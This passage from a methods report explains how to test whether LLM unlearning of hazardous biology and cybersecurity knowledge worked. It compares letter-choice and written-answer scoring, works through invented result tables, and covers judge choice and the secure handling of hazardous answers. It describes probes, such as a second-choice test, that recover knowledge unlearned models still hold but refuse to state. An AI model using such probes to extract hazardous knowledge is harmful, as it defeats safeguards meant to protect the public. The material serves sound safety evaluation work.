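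4. Ask the letter version in another fresh conversation, with the correct answer in each position in turn. Combine tokens that mean the same letter, such as "B" and "b". Easley and Farquhar saw many cases in which this changed the model's top choice.
5. Record how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is one of the letters. A low figure means that the model wouldn't have answered in the required form.
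6. Label each written answer as correct, wrong, refused or nonsense, with vague answers counted as wrong. A reply that begins with a refusal and then names royal jelly is correct, since the user has learned the answer.
7. Have specialists mark a sample by hand without knowing which model wrote each answer.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the share of valid answers alongside accuracy, which is close to step 5. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a valid answer to only 92.8% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 98.4% of the biology questions. A tester who didn't have this share for the original model might blame unlearning for all the invalid answers.

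For step 6, a laboratory can adapt the judge that Easley and Farquhar used in tests of harmful requests. Their judge, Gemini, divided its probability among four labels: refusal, harmless redirection, nonsense and harmful compliance. They included nonsense because the judge might otherwise label broken text as harmful. They sent each answer separately after noticing that answers judged in a batch could affect one another's labels. They set the threshold for harmful compliance at 60% by comparison with human judgments.

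The choice of judge affects absolute scores more than rankings. Fan and colleagues' original model scored 70% with a small NLI model, 72% with a larger one and 62% with GPT-4o-mini, while the ELM model scored 38%, 40% and 31% with the same judges. A laboratory that wants a fixed pass mark therefore needs to use the same judge every time. *CAP* (2026) averages five runs of GPT-4o on each answer, which reduces random variation but does not remove mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

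Correct answers are rare after successful unlearning, so a random sample for hand-marking would contain very few. Checking every answer the judge labelled correct, plus a random sample of the rest, works better. If specialists find no correct answers among 200 of the rest, up to about 1.5% of the rest could still be correct.

### Crossing the two results

Suppose a laboratory tests two unlearned models on 1,000 questions. For each model, it sorts the questions by whether the model chose the correct letter and whether its written answer entailed the reference answer. The numbers are invented.

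| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter correct, answer entailed | 120 | 20 |
| Letter correct, answer not entailed | 180 | 480 |
| Letter wrong, answer entailed | 40 | 5 |
| Letter wrong, answer not entailed | 660 | 495 |
| **Accuracy** | 30% | 50% |
| **Entailment score** | 16% | 2.5% |

Both models have higher accuracy than entailment, which could mean that they recognise answers they don't write. Guessing produces the same gap, however. Let $m$ be the number of questions without an entailed answer, $h$ the number of these on which the model recognises the right option, and $g$ its chance of picking the right letter on the others. The number of questions with only the letter correct is then $n_L=h+g(m-h)$, so

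$$h=\frac{n_L-g\,m}{1-g}$$

Model A gave no entailed answer on 840 questions. Guessing alone would produce about 210 correct letters on these, and the model got 180, so there is no sign of hidden recognition. The shortfall of 30 is 2.4 standard errors, slightly more than chance would usually produce. A preference for one letter could explain the shortfall if the tester used only one order of the options.

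Model B has 975 such questions, and guessing accounts for about 244 of its 480 correct letters. The formula gives

$$h=\frac{480-0.25\times 975}{0.75}=315$$

Model B therefore seems to recognise about 315 answers that it doesn't write, give or take 29 for luck in guessing. Its 25 entailed answers may be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of answers would produce about that many.

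The estimate depends heavily on $g$. A value of 25% assumes that the options contain no clues, so the tester should replace it with the score from a choices-only test on the same 975 questions. If that score were 40%, the estimate would be (480 − 390) ÷ 0.6 = 150, less than half the 315 obtained with 25%. A reference model is best for this test. The original model may spot the right option partly through knowledge the developer wanted to remove, which would make $g$ too high. The unlearned model may be too damaged to use the clues, or may still use hidden knowledge to choose among the options. Without a reference model, a laboratory can report the range from 150 to 315.

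When a paper gives only the two totals, Raman and colleagues' formula for the advantage gained from seeing options provides a rough substitute:

$$E=\left(A_{\text{MC}}-\frac{1}{k}\right)-A_{\text{FT}}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

$A_{\text{MC}}$ is multiple-choice accuracy with $k$ options, and $A_{\text{FT}}$ is accuracy on written answers. The result for model B is 23.1%, or 231 questions per thousand, close to the crossed table's count of 236 correct letters that guessing can't explain. For model A the result is −7%, compared with −3% from the crossed table. The two methods differ by exactly the number of questions with an entailed answer and a wrong letter, which can't be calculated from the totals alone.

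The labels on the written answers can help explain the 315. The table divides model B's 975 questions, again with invented numbers and $g$ at 25%.

| Written answer | Questions | Letter correct | Expected from guessing | Estimated recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 780 | 420 | 195 | 300 |
| Wrong | 175 | 55 | 44 | 15 |
| Nonsense | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Model B refused to answer nearly all the questions for which it chose the correct option, which suggests that it retains the knowledge but refuses to give it. If it had answered most of the 315 incorrectly instead, the better explanation would be that it can pick out the correct answer but can't produce it.

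### From a pattern to the next test

A laboratory can narrow down the possible causes by measuring utility in both formats. In the table, "low" entailment means a score no higher than the reference model's, or no higher than the judge's false-positive rate if there is no reference model.

| Accuracy | Entailment, options hidden | Utility | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Normal | Unlearning removed little | Compare both scores with the original model's |
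| High | Low | Normal | Refusal; recognition without recall; clues in the options; a judge that misses correct answers | Split the results by label; run the choices-only test; hand-mark a sample |
| Near 25% | Low | Normal | Erased knowledge; unreachable knowledge; a disturbed ranking of letters | Reorder the options; ask for a second choice; train further beside a reference model |
| Near 25% | Low | Normal overall, poor in neighbouring subjects | Unlearning that spread too far | Ask questions with the answer in a supplied passage |
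| Near 25% | Low | Poor, especially in writing | General damage | Ask harmless questions in the same format and count nonsense |
| Near 25% | High | Normal | Disturbed letters with recall intact; a lenient judge | Reorder the options; hand-mark the entailed answers |
| Well below 25% | Any | Any | Avoidance of correct answers; one letter chosen throughout | Count the letters; reorder the options |

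Unlearning can damage knowledge close to the target without much change in the overall MMLU score. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) therefore also reports an average score for harmless neighbouring subjects, such as college biology and genetics for WMDP biology. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology for the same purpose. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with what WMDP tests, so a lower score in either may be part of what the developer wanted.

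The second-choice test applies when accuracy is near 25%. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, told unlearned models that their first answer was wrong and removed it from the options. On WMDP biology, models treated with gradient ascent or NPO then chose correctly 51% to 68% of the time, and RMU models 35% to 37%, where guessing among three options would give 33%. Three of the gradient ascent and NPO models had started with the same accuracy, 24.90%, which suggests that they had been choosing the same letter for every question. The test is good evidence that knowledge remains, but it overstates what a user could get, because the tester knows which first answers are wrong.

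Developers hope for low scores in both formats with normal utility, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. Further training on the forget set can help interpret it, provided a reference model gets the same training. Fan and colleagues trained for 100 steps with four texts per step.

### Cost and the handling of hazardous answers

Letter scoring takes one pass through the model per question, or four if the correct answer appears in each position. Epifantsev and colleagues collected 36,680 written answers from Llama and 29,344 from Qwen. At the 256-token limit, Llama's answers alone could have totalled 9.4 million tokens. Searching them for refusal phrases took little compute, but labelling them by content would have taken another 36,680 calls to a judge. Testing twelve unlearned models this way would produce about 440,000 answers. A laboratory can avoid most of this work by taking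 one greedy answer to every question and drawing further samples only for a random subset.

At two minutes per answer, a specialist would need ten hours to mark 300 answers by hand for each model. A second marker would double the total specialist time.

The written answers also need protection. Unlike letter scoring, an open test produces text on pathogens or software attacks, labelled as correct or incorrect. The original model's answers are probably the most sensitive, because it hasn't undergone unlearning. WMDP's reference answers are already public, so a one-sentence reply that only repeats one adds little risk, but a longer reply can go beyond the reference. *CAP* asks for a brief explanation instead of a letter, which gives the judge more to assess but also makes extra detail more likely.

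Short answers are therefore safer as well as easier to judge. A laboratory can run the judge on its own machines, since sending answers to a commercial model puts them on another company's servers. It can also restrict access to the answers, delete them after marking and keep only the labels, and publish counts instead of examples. Nobody can re-mark deleted answers with a better judge, so a laboratory may prefer to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period.

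Ranking the hidden options by probability, as O'Brien and colleagues did, avoids the storage problem because the model writes nothing. This method can't detect refusals or nonsense, but a laboratory without secure storage could use it on hazardous questions and test the model's written answers on harmless ones.

### What institutes and developers have reported

In a joint project of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge only by multiple choice and ranking. They considered multiple choice a practical format for models without chat training.

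O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filtered harmful content from training data. None gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluations scored multiple-choice letters, written answers or both.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend that any safety assessment citing multiple-choice scores also report an open-ended test. A developer could do this without releasing hazardous text by publishing the four counts from the crossed table, the refusal and nonsense rates, the choices-only score and the judge's error rates.
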